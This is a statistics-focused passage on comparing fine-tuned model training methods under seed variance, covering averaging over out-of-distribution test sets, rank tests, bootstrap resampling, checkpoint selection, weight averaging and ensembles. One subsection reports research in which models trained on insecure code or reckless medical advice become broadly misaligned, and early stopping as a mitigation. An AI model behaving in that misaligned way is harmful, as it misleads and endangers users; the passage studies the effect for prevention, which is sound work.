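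Showing that two methods are equally good requires an experiment designed for that purpose. The team first chooses a margin, the largest difference it would consider unimportant. It can then claim practical equality at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within this margin of zero. With a margin of 2 points on HANS, the team needs about 11 runs per method for 80% power, even if the methods are exactly equal. With three runs per method and a typical estimate of the spread, the interval would extend 2.6 points to each side of the estimated difference, which is too wide to fit within the margin.

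Knopov and Shvai began their work after an earlier study by Knopov, with two runs per method, failed to show that two ways of training an image model scored within 0.01 of each other. Given the spread in those runs, the study had only about a 3% chance of showing this. Reaching 80% power would have taken 12 runs per method if the methods were equal, and about 42 if the true difference was the observed 0.0056. Knopov and Shvai advise against relying on their formula for fewer than five runs per method.

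A team that can do only a few training runs can detect smaller differences by comparing fewer methods. Dividing twelve runs among four methods gives three each, enough to detect differences of 3.1σ. Using them for only the two most important methods gives six each, enough to detect differences of 1.8σ. The team can also choose an outcome that varies less between seeds, such as an average over several OOD test sets, as long as it chooses before seeing the scores. If the interval for the difference still includes both zero and differences large enough to matter, the comparison is undecided.

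## Why does averaging over several out-of-distribution test sets help, and when does it fail?

A seed that gives an unusually low score on one OOD test set may give an unusually high score on another. Averaging each run's scores over several sets cancels some of this variation, so the average usually varies less between seeds than a score on a single set. The benefit is largest when scores on different sets don't rise and fall together.

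### The variance of an average

Suppose a team tests every run on K sets, each with a seed spread of σ. Let ρ be the average correlation, across seeds, between the scores on two sets. The variance of a run's average score M is 1/K² times the sum of K variances, each equal to σ², and K(K − 1) covariances, which average ρσ²:

Var(M) = (1/K²) × [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/K) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

This is the same formula as for correlated examples, with whole test sets in place of single examples. With four sets and a spread of 3 points on each, the average has a spread of 1.5 points if ρ = 0 and 2.4 if ρ = 0.5. If ρ = 1, averaging does not reduce the spread.

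The table extends this to other numbers of test sets and gives the number of runs per method needed to detect a two-point difference with 80% power, calculated with the sample-size formula.

| Sets | Spread of the average, ρ = 0 | Runs per method | Spread of the average, ρ = 0.5 | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 36 | 3.0 | 36 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 18 | 2.6 | 27 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 9 | 2.4 | 23 |
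| 8 | 1.1 | 5 | 2.3 | 20 |
| Unlimited | 0 | minimum | 2.1 | 18 |

Testing a finished model usually takes far less compute than training another one, so even the smaller saving is worthwhile. But correlation between the test sets soon limits that saving. K sets with correlation ρ reduce the variance as much as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent sets would. At ρ = 0.5, four sets reduce it as much as 1.6 independent sets, and no number of sets can reduce it more than two independent sets would.

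The reduction in runs also depends on the method improving the average by the full two points. If it improves one of the four sets by two points and leaves the other three unchanged, the average rises by only half a point. Detecting that would take 142 runs per method even at ρ = 0, compared with 36 on the one set that improved. A team testing whether a method stops models from relying on the word-overlap shortcut should therefore use HANS. An average is better suited to claims about OOD performance in general.

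### Average within each seed first

To find the spread of the average, the team has to average over sets within each seed and then take the standard deviation over seeds. Here are invented scores for three seeds on three sets:

| | Set X | Set Y | Set Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70.0 |
| Seed 2 | 66 | 67 | 81 | 71.3 |
| Seed 3 | 54 | 73 | 79 | 68.7 |
| Seed spread | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1.3 |

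The three averages have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Averaging the three sets' standard deviations gives 3.3, which would be correct only if their scores were perfectly correlated across seeds. Treating the sets as independent gives √(36 + 9 + 1)/3, or 2.3, which is also too high because scores on X and Y moved in opposite directions. The standard deviation of all nine scores is 9.3, mostly because Z is easier than X, a difference unrelated to the seed.

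The correct order doesn't require an estimate of ρ, since the per-seed averages already reflect every covariance. This helps because a correlation estimated from a few seeds is very unreliable. If scores on two test sets are independent and normally distributed, their sample correlation across three seeds will be above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time.

To compare two methods, the team can apply Welch's test to the per-seed averages. Mao and colleagues similarly average each run's scores over the checkpoints in each phase of pretraining, then compare those averages across seeds.

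Counting the test sets as extra runs is a mistake, because three runs on four sets give twelve scores but only three independent averages. With a spread of 3 points on each set and ρ = 0.5, the 95% interval for the method's mean should typically extend about 5.9 points to each side. A team that removed the differences in difficulty between sets and then treated the twelve scores as independent would get an interval of about 2 points to each side.

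### Do scores on different sets move together?

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between test sets in the final scores of runs with different seeds. Two NLI studies measured a related quantity, the correlation between test sets during training.

In their study of fifteen NLI test sets, Zhou and colleagues saved each run every 500 steps, which gave 117 checkpoints. For each pair of sets, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets' accuracies across a run's checkpoints, then averaged it over seeds. The average was above 0.95 among SNLI and the two MNLI sets but low for other pairs, especially the word-overlap or numerical stress test with MNLI or SNLI.

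Such a correlation arises partly because a model improves on many tests as it learns the task. Boglioni and colleagues tried to remove that common trend for OPT and OLMo2. For each OOD set, they used three runs to fit a curve that predicts a checkpoint's OOD score from its in-distribution score. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. If the curves predict 60% on HANS and 70% on RTE for a checkpoint with 90% in-distribution accuracy, and it scores 64% and 73%, its residuals are +4 and +3 points. The partial correlation between two sets is the correlation between their residuals.

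They calculated this correlation for all 21 pairs of seven OOD sets and found no stable pattern. Some correlations were strongly positive and others negative, and the sign for the same pair could change from one model to another. The correlations did not get stronger in larger models, and they were similar after training on MNLI and on SNLI.

Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. OPT's accuracy on WNLI and PAWS stayed within a few points of 50% at every model size, so its residuals there may be almost entirely chance variation. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent checkpoints would. Still, the results don't support the assumption that a model that does well on one OOD set will do well on another.

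Neither study measured ρ. Two scores can rise together during every run even if the seed that finishes highest on one test set is only average on the other, or worse. Final scores can also be correlated across seeds when the fluctuations within each run are uncorrelated.

Few studies have directly measured how strongly test sets correlate across seeds, and their results differ widely. Among Jordan's ImageNet classifiers, accuracy on sketches was almost unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet, so averaging those two sets would reduce seed variance nearly as much as averaging two independent sets. The HANS templates are much more strongly correlated. In the most variable category, the spreads McCoy and colleagues report for the five templates and for their average imply a mean correlation of about 0.8. If the spreads were equal, averaging five sets with that correlation would reduce seed variance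 only as much as averaging 1.2 independent sets.

This suggests choosing sets that test different weaknesses, although two cases are weak evidence. Even then, some runs may do badly on every set, as one of Tartaglini and colleagues' vision transformers did.

### Accuracy on the line

The well-known results in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) seem to make the choice of OOD sets almost irrelevant. The paper compared in-distribution and OOD accuracy across more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. On many datasets, the models fell close to a straight line after each accuracy was rescaled with the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). R² was 0.997 for 1,060 CIFAR-10 models on a newly collected test set, 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2, and 0.984 for 162 models that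 classified satellite images from later years. Changing the model's size, training time or amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it.

If every OOD set behaved like this, in-distribution accuracy would be enough to rank very different models, but not copies of one model. Miller and colleagues' models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, varied widely in accuracy. Fine-tuned copies of BERT differ by only a few tenths of a point on MNLI, so a line would predict almost identical OOD scores for them, and most of the variation between seeds would appear as scatter around it. R² can be high despite this scatter. If the line accounts for a standard deviation of 10 points between models and the seed adds a standard deviation of 1.5 points, R² is still 0.98.

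The pattern has exceptions. On Camelyon17, a test of tumour detection with tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% (guessing) to 95%. The variation remained large after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs, so the seed was not the only cause. They suspect that similarity between images from the same slide or hospital contributes. In an experiment with CIFAR-10, OOD accuracy varied more when they filled a test set with altered copies of a few pictures.

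Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the relationship, to an R² of 0.44, although R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the pictures. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant input features can even make the correlation negative. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects further counterexamples, including BERT's seeds on HANS.

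### When the average misleads

Near-duplicate test sets can make an average noisier. The synthetic part of EQUATE consists mostly of the numerical stress test, so a run that does badly on one also does badly on the other. If those two sets are perfectly correlated and all others are independent, BERT-base's average over its twelve analysis sets has a spread of 0.63 points. Leaving out the synthetic part of EQUATE lowers the spread to 0.40, even though the average then covers only eleven sets.

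One noisy set can have a similar effect without any duplication. For BERT-base, the average of HANS and the negation and word-overlap stress tests would have a spread of 0.62 points if the three were independent. Adding the numerical test would raise the spread to 1.05, and that test would account for 80% of the variance. Adding an uncorrelated set to an average of K sets makes the average noisier if the new set's spread is more than √(2K + 1) times the average's current spread. If arithmetic matters to its claim, the team can report the numerical test separately and plan enough runs for it, but it should decide this before seeing the scores.

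More seeds don't help when a method's real effects on different test sets cancel out. If it gains 8 points on a challenge set and loses 8 on natural text, its average score stays the same, and extra runs only make the estimate of that zero change more precise.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that opposite trends can also exist within one OOD set. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and searched each OOD set for examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. For chest X-ray classifiers, the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on the full OOD set but −0.60 on a selected 77% of it. For toxic-comment detectors ranging from BERT to GPT-2, they found a negative correlation on about half of the OOD set.

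A search over so many examples could find a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models they had not used in the search. Random subsets of the same sizes still showed the positive correlation. Because the search looked for examples with the opposite trend, the subsets it found show that an average can conceal such a trend, but not that a typical subset has it.

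Choosing the test sets after seeing the results can change which model wins. After training on 128 SNLI examples, OLMo2 32B averaged 70.2% over Boglioni and colleagues' seven OOD sets, and OPT 30B averaged 63.9%. But OPT leads by 5.9 points on the average of MNLI, SciTail and RTE, and it has the higher average in five of the 35 possible choices of three sets. Even if two methods are equally good everywhere, comparing them separately on seven independent sets at the 5% level gives a 30% chance of at least one significant difference.

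Tests meant to measure the same ability can rank models differently. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, compared six kinds of model on 18 data splits, most of which test compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For each pair of splits, they calculated Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on both splits minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.22, so two splits agreed on which of two models was better about 61% of the time. For the same split with different seeds, τ was 0.76, or about 88% agreement, so seed noise explains only part of the disagreement between splits.

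The source of the data mattered more than the type of generalisation a split tested. Splits of human-written datasets agreed more with each other (0.54) than splits of rule-generated datasets did (0.22). Four rule-generated sets therefore cannot replace a more varied selection. The team should choose the sets and their weights in advance and publish the score on each set alongside the average.

### Raw means, standardised scores and ranks

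The comparison between OLMo2 and OPT also shows how much the method of combining test sets matters. The table's third column divides OLMo2's lead by the two models' pooled seed spread, assuming the published ± figures are standard deviations. The last column ranks the leads by absolute size and keeps their signs.

| Test set | OLMo2's lead (points) | Lead in seed spreads | Signed rank |
|---|---|---|---|
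| WNLI | +21.9 | +18.0 | +7 |
| PAWS | +19.9 | +6.7 | +6 |
| SciTail | −16.1 | −3.6 | −5 |
| ANLI | +12.4 | +6.0 | +4 |
| HANS | +7.9 | +1.8 | +3 |
| MNLI | −1.9 | −0.4 | −2 |
| RTE | +0.2 | +0.1 | +1 |
| Average | +6.3 | +4.1 | +2 |

The raw mean is the easiest result to interpret, because it is in points of accuracy. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, objects that such averages are meaningless if scores on different sets are not comparable, and that one extreme result can outweigh all the others. Demšar makes an exception for closely related problems. These seven sets arguably qualify, since they are all scored by accuracy on the same two-label task, rather than by a mix of measures such as accuracy and word error rate.

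Guessing gives different scores on test sets with different numbers of labels, so the scores need adjusting before averaging. A common adjustment is (score − chance)/(100 − chance). BERT-base's 62.3% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, becomes 25%, and its 39.0% on the three-label numerical test becomes about 9%. This puts the scores on a common scale but magnifies the seed spread, which doubles on HANS.

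Dividing by the seed spread stops a noisy test set from dominating the average, but a set whose scores barely vary between seeds can dominate instead. WNLI accounts for 63% of the total in the third column, partly because OPT scored close to chance there and so hardly varied. A team that standardises should take the spreads from earlier runs of a baseline and use the same ones for both methods.

Demšar recommends comparing two methods over many sets with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the last column. OLMo2's positive ranks add up to 21 and its negative ranks to 7. If each rank were equally likely to be positive or negative, a split at least this uneven would occur 30% of the time (p = 0.30). With five sets, the test can't reach the 5% level even if one method wins on all of them.

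For more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each data set and compares their average ranks. In an example with four versions of a decision-tree program and 14 data sets, the test showed a significant difference among the four. The follow-up test showed no significant difference between any pair, because it required average ranks to differ by at least 1.25 and the best and worst versions differed by only 1.18.

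Both tests treat the data sets as independent, which is reasonable if each set has its own training data and its own trained models. This assumption fails when a team tests the same fine-tuned runs on every set, because a lucky run can then win on several sets at once. Suppose two methods are equally good, there are six sets, and ρ = 0.5. One method will lead on all six sets 29% of the time, and the signed-rank test will then give p = 0.03. With independent sets, this would happen only 3% of the time. Extra runs shrink the leads but not the correlation between them, so the error rate stays at 29%. A permutation test that relabels whole runs, moving all of a run's scores together, avoids this problem.

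Ranks also don't reflect how noisy each score is. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) proposes a model of both the noise within each data set and the differences between data sets, and the tutorial *Time for a change* (2016) explains the same approach. The model is less likely than the signed-rank test to indicate a difference.

### Resampling seeds and sets

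The bootstrap can give an interval for any of these averages, but the resampling must match how the runs produced the scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend resampling runs separately for each task. They studied programs trained separately on each of 26 Atari games, so the result on one game is independent of the result on another.

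A fine-tuned model has the same weights on every OOD test set, so the team should resample whole seeds, keeping each seed's scores together. With four sets, a spread of 3 points on each, and a correlation between sets of ρ = 0.5, resampling the sets separately would put the spread of the average near 1.5 points instead of 2.4. Even with correct resampling, the interval will be too narrow when there are few seeds, as Agarwal and colleagues also found with three runs.

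"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores before averaging. This is useful for Atari, where a program can score many times higher than a person on a few games, and those scores would dominate an ordinary mean. It is less useful for OOD tests because accuracies can't exceed 100%. It could also discard the failures that a challenge set is designed to reveal.

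An interval computed by resampling only seeds applies only to the chosen test sets. For OLMo2's lead of 6.3 points on those seven sets, the 95% interval over seeds extends about 3 points to each side if ρ is near 0 and about 7 if ρ is near 1. ρ can't be calculated from the published means and spreads, which is one more reason to publish every run's scores. A claim that OLMo2 would also do better on other OOD sets has to account for the choice of sets. If the seven were a random sample of possible shifts, a t-interval based on the seven leads would run from −6 to +19 points.

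A team can resample both seeds and test sets to account for the uncertainty from each. But researchers rarely choose OOD test sets at random, and four test sets are as small a sample as four runs.

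## Can training or checkpoint choice reduce the spread?

The number of runs a comparison needs grows with the square of the seed spread, so halving the spread cuts the number of runs to a quarter. On the numerical stress test, where BERT-base has a spread of 3.76 points, detecting a two-point difference takes 56 runs of each method. With half that spread, it would take 14.

A team needs about 18 runs with a new recipe and 18 without it to confirm, with 80% power, that the recipe halves the spread. That many runs could be worthwhile for the numerical test but not for HANS, where nine runs of each method are already enough to detect a two-point difference. Most teams therefore have to rely on the limited published evidence.

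### Swings within a run

OOD accuracy can change sharply between consecutive checkpoints. When Zhou and colleagues tracked BERT-base during training, its accuracy on MNLI and SNLI followed smooth curves, but its accuracy on the numerical stress test could differ greatly between neighbouring checkpoints. They think these swings very likely cause some of the spread between finished runs, since each run stops at an arbitrary point in them.

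Larger models can behave the same way. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023), fine-tuned OPT 13B on 128 NLI examples with three seeds and tracked its accuracy on the word-overlap part of HANS. In some runs, accuracy changed dramatically after about 75 steps. Each seed also selected a different set of training examples, which may explain the differences between runs but not the changes within a single run.

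Averaging a run's scores over its last few checkpoints removes some of this noise. Suppose that runs differ in their underlying level with a standard deviation of σ_b, and that each run swings around its own level with a standard deviation of σ_w. If m checkpoints are far enough apart to be independent, the variance of their average across runs is

σ_b² + σ_w²/m.

If the standard deviation is 3 points between runs (σ_b) and 2 points within a run (σ_w), the spread is 3.6 points for one checkpoint and 3.2 for an average of four. Averaging more checkpoints can't bring it below 3, because averaging within a run doesn't remove the differences between runs.

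OOD accuracy can differ widely between runs even when it fluctuates little within each run, so a smooth training curve is no evidence that another seed would give a similar result. Boglioni and colleagues plotted single fine-tuning runs and found that OPT 30B's OOD accuracy oscillated while OLMo2 32B's did not. Yet after training on SNLI, OLMo2 had the larger spread across runs on MNLI, at 5.1 points compared with OPT's 3.9.

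### Choosing checkpoints on the challenge set

Teams usually keep the checkpoint with the best in-distribution score, but that score is a poor predictor of the OOD score. Zhou and colleagues tested whether choosing checkpoints with examples from the analysis sets themselves would reduce the spread. For each set, they used 80% of the examples to choose a checkpoint from each BERT-base run and the other 20% to test it. For comparison, they also chose checkpoints by accuracy on MNLI. The table shows results for six of the twelve sets.

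| Test set | Mean, chosen on MNLI (%) | Mean, chosen on the set itself (%) | Spread, chosen on MNLI (points) | Spread, chosen on the set itself (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6 | 64.3 | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| Stress test, word overlap | 59.9 | 66.0 | 0.88 | 2.70 |
| Stress test, antonyms | 62.9 | 67.2 | 1.60 | 1.83 |
| Stress test, numerical | 41.1 | 48.2 | 3.49 | 2.64 |
| EQUATE, synthetic | 41.3 | 47.6 | 3.19 | 1.86 |
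| SICK | 57.3 | 59.3 | 0.55 | 1.26 |

The mean rose on eleven of the twelve sets, but the spread rose on seven and fell on only five. On the word-overlap test, the spread tripled, so detecting a given difference would take about nine times as many runs. The spread may have grown because some runs passed through a much better checkpoint than others, and choosing checkpoints by their test-set scores exposes that difference.

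The decreases are weak evidence. If each figure comes from ten runs, as in the rest of the study, one spread has to be about twice the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in an F-test. Only the increases on the word-overlap test and SICK are that large. The test is only a rough guide here, because it assumes the two sets of scores are independent, but both come from the same runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that poor checkpoint selection is not the whole problem, because different seeds produce models with different OOD abilities.

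### What selection on OOD data changes

A HANS score normally measures how well a model handles a shift that nobody prepared it for. If a team uses labelled HANS examples to pick the checkpoint, the score instead measures how well the model can do with that help, and the result can be different. Using such examples may be realistic for a company that knows what kind of data its model will face.

Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned OPT models of seven sizes on 16 examples. When they chose checkpoints by in-distribution accuracy, only the largest models did well on HANS. When they chose by HANS accuracy, smaller models did well too, and seven of ten runs of the 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on RTE scored at least as high on HANS as on RTE. However, they used the same HANS examples to choose checkpoints and to test them, and they acknowledge that a team with that many labelled examples would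 do better to train on them.

Picking the best checkpoint also favours methods whose scores vary more. If a method's scores at ten independent checkpoints have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score is on average 7.7 points above the method's mean. With a standard deviation of 1 point, it is 1.5 points above. Two such methods with the same mean would appear about 6 points apart.

Choosing between checkpoints takes more examples when the differences between them are smaller. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 random HANS examples were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones, and that accuracy on those 50 correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on all HANS examples during training. This is plausible for HANS, where many answers change together and the swings are large. But at 50% accuracy, item sampling error on 50 examples is about 7 points, which is too large to detect small differences.

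*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book (Verma, 2026), reports that one checkpoint of a model trained to use a search engine scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500. The leads that had guided the choice of checkpoint disappeared on the larger set.

A team could choose checkpoints on one OOD set and test them on another, so that the selection doesn't bias the test scores. The choice may not help, though, because scores on different OOD sets often don't rise and fall together. Zhou and colleagues warn that analysis sets are easy to overfit and suggest using them to probe the effects of changes to a model rather than as benchmarks.

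### Longer and gentler training

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) recommends training for more steps with a small learning rate and a gradual warm-up, which prevents most failed runs. This recipe can't reduce BERT-base's spread on HANS, though, because none of the BERT-base runs had failed.

The OPT runs whose HANS scores varied so widely used this recipe. Mosbach and colleagues trained for 40 passes with a learning rate that rose gradually to 0.00001 over the first 10% of steps and then stayed constant. With 128 examples, however, 40 passes came to only about 150 steps. The 2020 study found that the number of steps matters more than the number of passes, so these runs are not a full test of long training. They do show that the recipe's settings are not enough to make OOD scores stable.

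### Averaging weights

Stochastic weight averaging replaces a run's final weights with the average of its weights at several points late in training. It takes little more computation than a single run, since all the points come from that run. In *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021) tried it on ALBERT-large, a relative of BERT, which they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used ten seeds with averaging and the same ten without. The averaged models trained normally for two passes, then continued at a constant learning rate, with their weights added to a running average after each pass.

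The main analysis excludes one seed because it did much worse than the others both with and without averaging. Over the remaining nine, the published validation accuracies have a mean of 94.6% and a spread of 0.32 points without averaging, and a mean of 94.8% and a spread of 0.47 points with it. Nine runs are too few to show that averaging increased the spread, but there is no sign that the spread fell.

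The OOD results come from CheckList, a collection of short tests for particular abilities, such as handling negation. Averaging slightly lowered most error rates, but two of the nine seeds became clearly worse at negation. On most tests, the models agreed on their mistakes about as little as before.

Averaging seemed to help more at first. Among the first four normal seeds, it raised agreement on validation-set mistakes, measured by Fleiss' kappa, from 0.23 to 0.36. After Khurana and colleagues added five more seeds, the increase was only from 0.39 to 0.41, so seed noise had nearly produced a false result in the smaller sample.

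Weight averaging may not reduce the spread much because all the averaged weights come from one run. It can smooth out that run's late fluctuations, but if the run has learned a shortcut, the averaged model will probably use it too. Averaging the weights of separate runs would be riskier because some pairs of BERT runs have a region of high loss between them, and their average could fall inside it.

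### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the answers of several separately trained models, for instance by majority vote. This can produce a better system, but it doesn't reduce the training a comparison needs. Five ensembles of five models take 25 training runs, which a team could instead use to estimate the method's mean.

Voting can reduce the spread less than averaging the scores does. In the earlier example, 80% of runs score 100% by following the correct rule and the rest score 0% by following a shortcut, for a spread of 40 points. The average score of five runs has a spread of 18 points. A vote among five models follows the correct rule in 94% of such groups and the shortcut in the rest, so its score has a spread of 23 points.

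Voting favors whichever rule more runs follow. If only 20% of runs follow the correct rule, single runs average 20%, but five-model ensembles average 6%. If the runs are evenly divided, voting leaves the spread at 50 points. On HANS's subject-object swaps, where BERT averaged 19%, voting would probably make the results more consistent mainly by making the ensembles wrong more often.

### Early stopping and emergent misalignment

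Schreiber and Goldstein, who studied models trained on insecure code, propose stopping training before the misalignment appears. For each affected run, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the model trained on insecure code was not significantly less aligned than the one trained on secure code. In five of the seven affected combinations of model and seed, that checkpoint had at least 90% of the coding skill the training was meant to teach, and the average over all seven was 93%.

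The last safe checkpoint can depend on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, and at step 12 the model had learned only 75% of the task. A stopping point chosen using the first seed would have been too late for the second. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe checkpoint was step 8 with both seeds.

"Safe" is also a generous label, since it means only that the test found no significant difference. By the same standard, Llama-3.1-70B counted as unaffected with one seed despite an effect of almost one point. Schreiber and Goldstein judged the checkpoints on the same alignment test they used to choose them, so new prompts might reveal misalignment at some of them.

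Early stopping worked less well when the training task was closer to the alignment test. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became significantly misaligned, and early stopping could not prevent this in any of them while keeping 90% of the task skill. GPT-4o's training service provides no intermediate checkpoints, but reducing the learning rate to 3% of the default shrank the model's alignment gap from 2.38 to 0.56 points while preserving 97.7% of task performance.

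These results show the size of the effect but not its spread, which can't be measured with only two seeds. Stopping early may well make runs more alike, but partly because they have had less time to move away from their shared starting point. A small spread would then mean that the behaviour had not yet developed, as with scores near chance.

### From 56 seeds to seven

Verma, who trained Qwen3-32B on mathematics with reinforcement learning, claims the most striking saving in seeds. One version stored the model's weights in the usual 16-bit format (BF16). The other was quantised, which means it stored them less precisely, in a 4-bit format (NF4). Verma reports that the quantised version had about a third of the seed spread, which cut the number of seeds needed to support the same claim from 56 to about seven.

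For a difference of about 4.5 points, the sample-size formula correctly gives 56 runs with a standard deviation of 8.5 points and 7 runs with one of 2.9 points. But each standard deviation comes from only four seeds, tested on 30 competition problems. With so few seeds, the larger standard deviation would have to be 3.9 times the smaller for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in an F-test, and it is 2.9 times (p of about 0.11). The 95% interval for the smaller standard deviation runs from 1.6 to 10.8 points, so the number of runs needed in that case could be anywhere from 3 to about 90.

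A more basic problem is that the four seeds were probably not four training runs. The same table gives a standard deviation of 4.1 points over four seeds for the original model, which had no further training, so those seeds can only have controlled how the model generated its answers. The trained models' seeds probably did the same. Generation noise alone could explain both results, since independent answers to 30 questions can produce a standard deviation of up to 9.1 points.

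Verma's own rule is that only the spread across independent training runs can justify a number of seeds. By that rule, the published figures don't show that quantisation reduces the number of training runs needed. The book's more general advice still holds that a larger test or more answers per question can reduce measurement noise with little compute, but neither removes differences between the trained models.

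### When both methods need the remedy

If a team compares two training methods and uses a remedy only to reduce noise, it needs to apply the remedy to both, with the same number of checkpoints to choose from and the same number of models in any ensemble. Otherwise the remedy's effect on the mean becomes part of the apparent difference between the methods. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, choosing checkpoints by their scores on the numerical test itself raised BERT's mean by 7 points, more than many new methods gain.

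A team testing a remedy should apply it to only one side of the comparison and keep everything else the same, including the tuning. Khurana and colleagues used the validation set to choose between two learning rates for each averaged model, but used one published setting for the ordinary models. Some of the averaged models' small gain in validation accuracy may come from that extra choice.

Mosbach and colleagues compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, which puts the examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. In-context learning has no checkpoints, so choosing them by OOD accuracy can only help fine-tuning. When they chose checkpoints by in-distribution accuracy instead, OPT 30B fine-tuned on 16 RTE examples scored 2 points lower on HANS than it did with in-context learning, and with MNLI examples the two methods were level. So their conclusion that fine-tuning generalises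 better at this size seems to depend at least partly on how they chose the checkpoints.

The team should choose its checkpoint rule before it sees the results, because different rules can favour different methods. In Verma's comparison of four ways to stabilise training, one method ranked first by validation accuracy at step 40 but fourth by highest training reward within 100 steps. Any remedy can also change the two methods' spreads by different amounts, so the team should estimate both spreads again with the remedy in place before deciding how many runs it needs.
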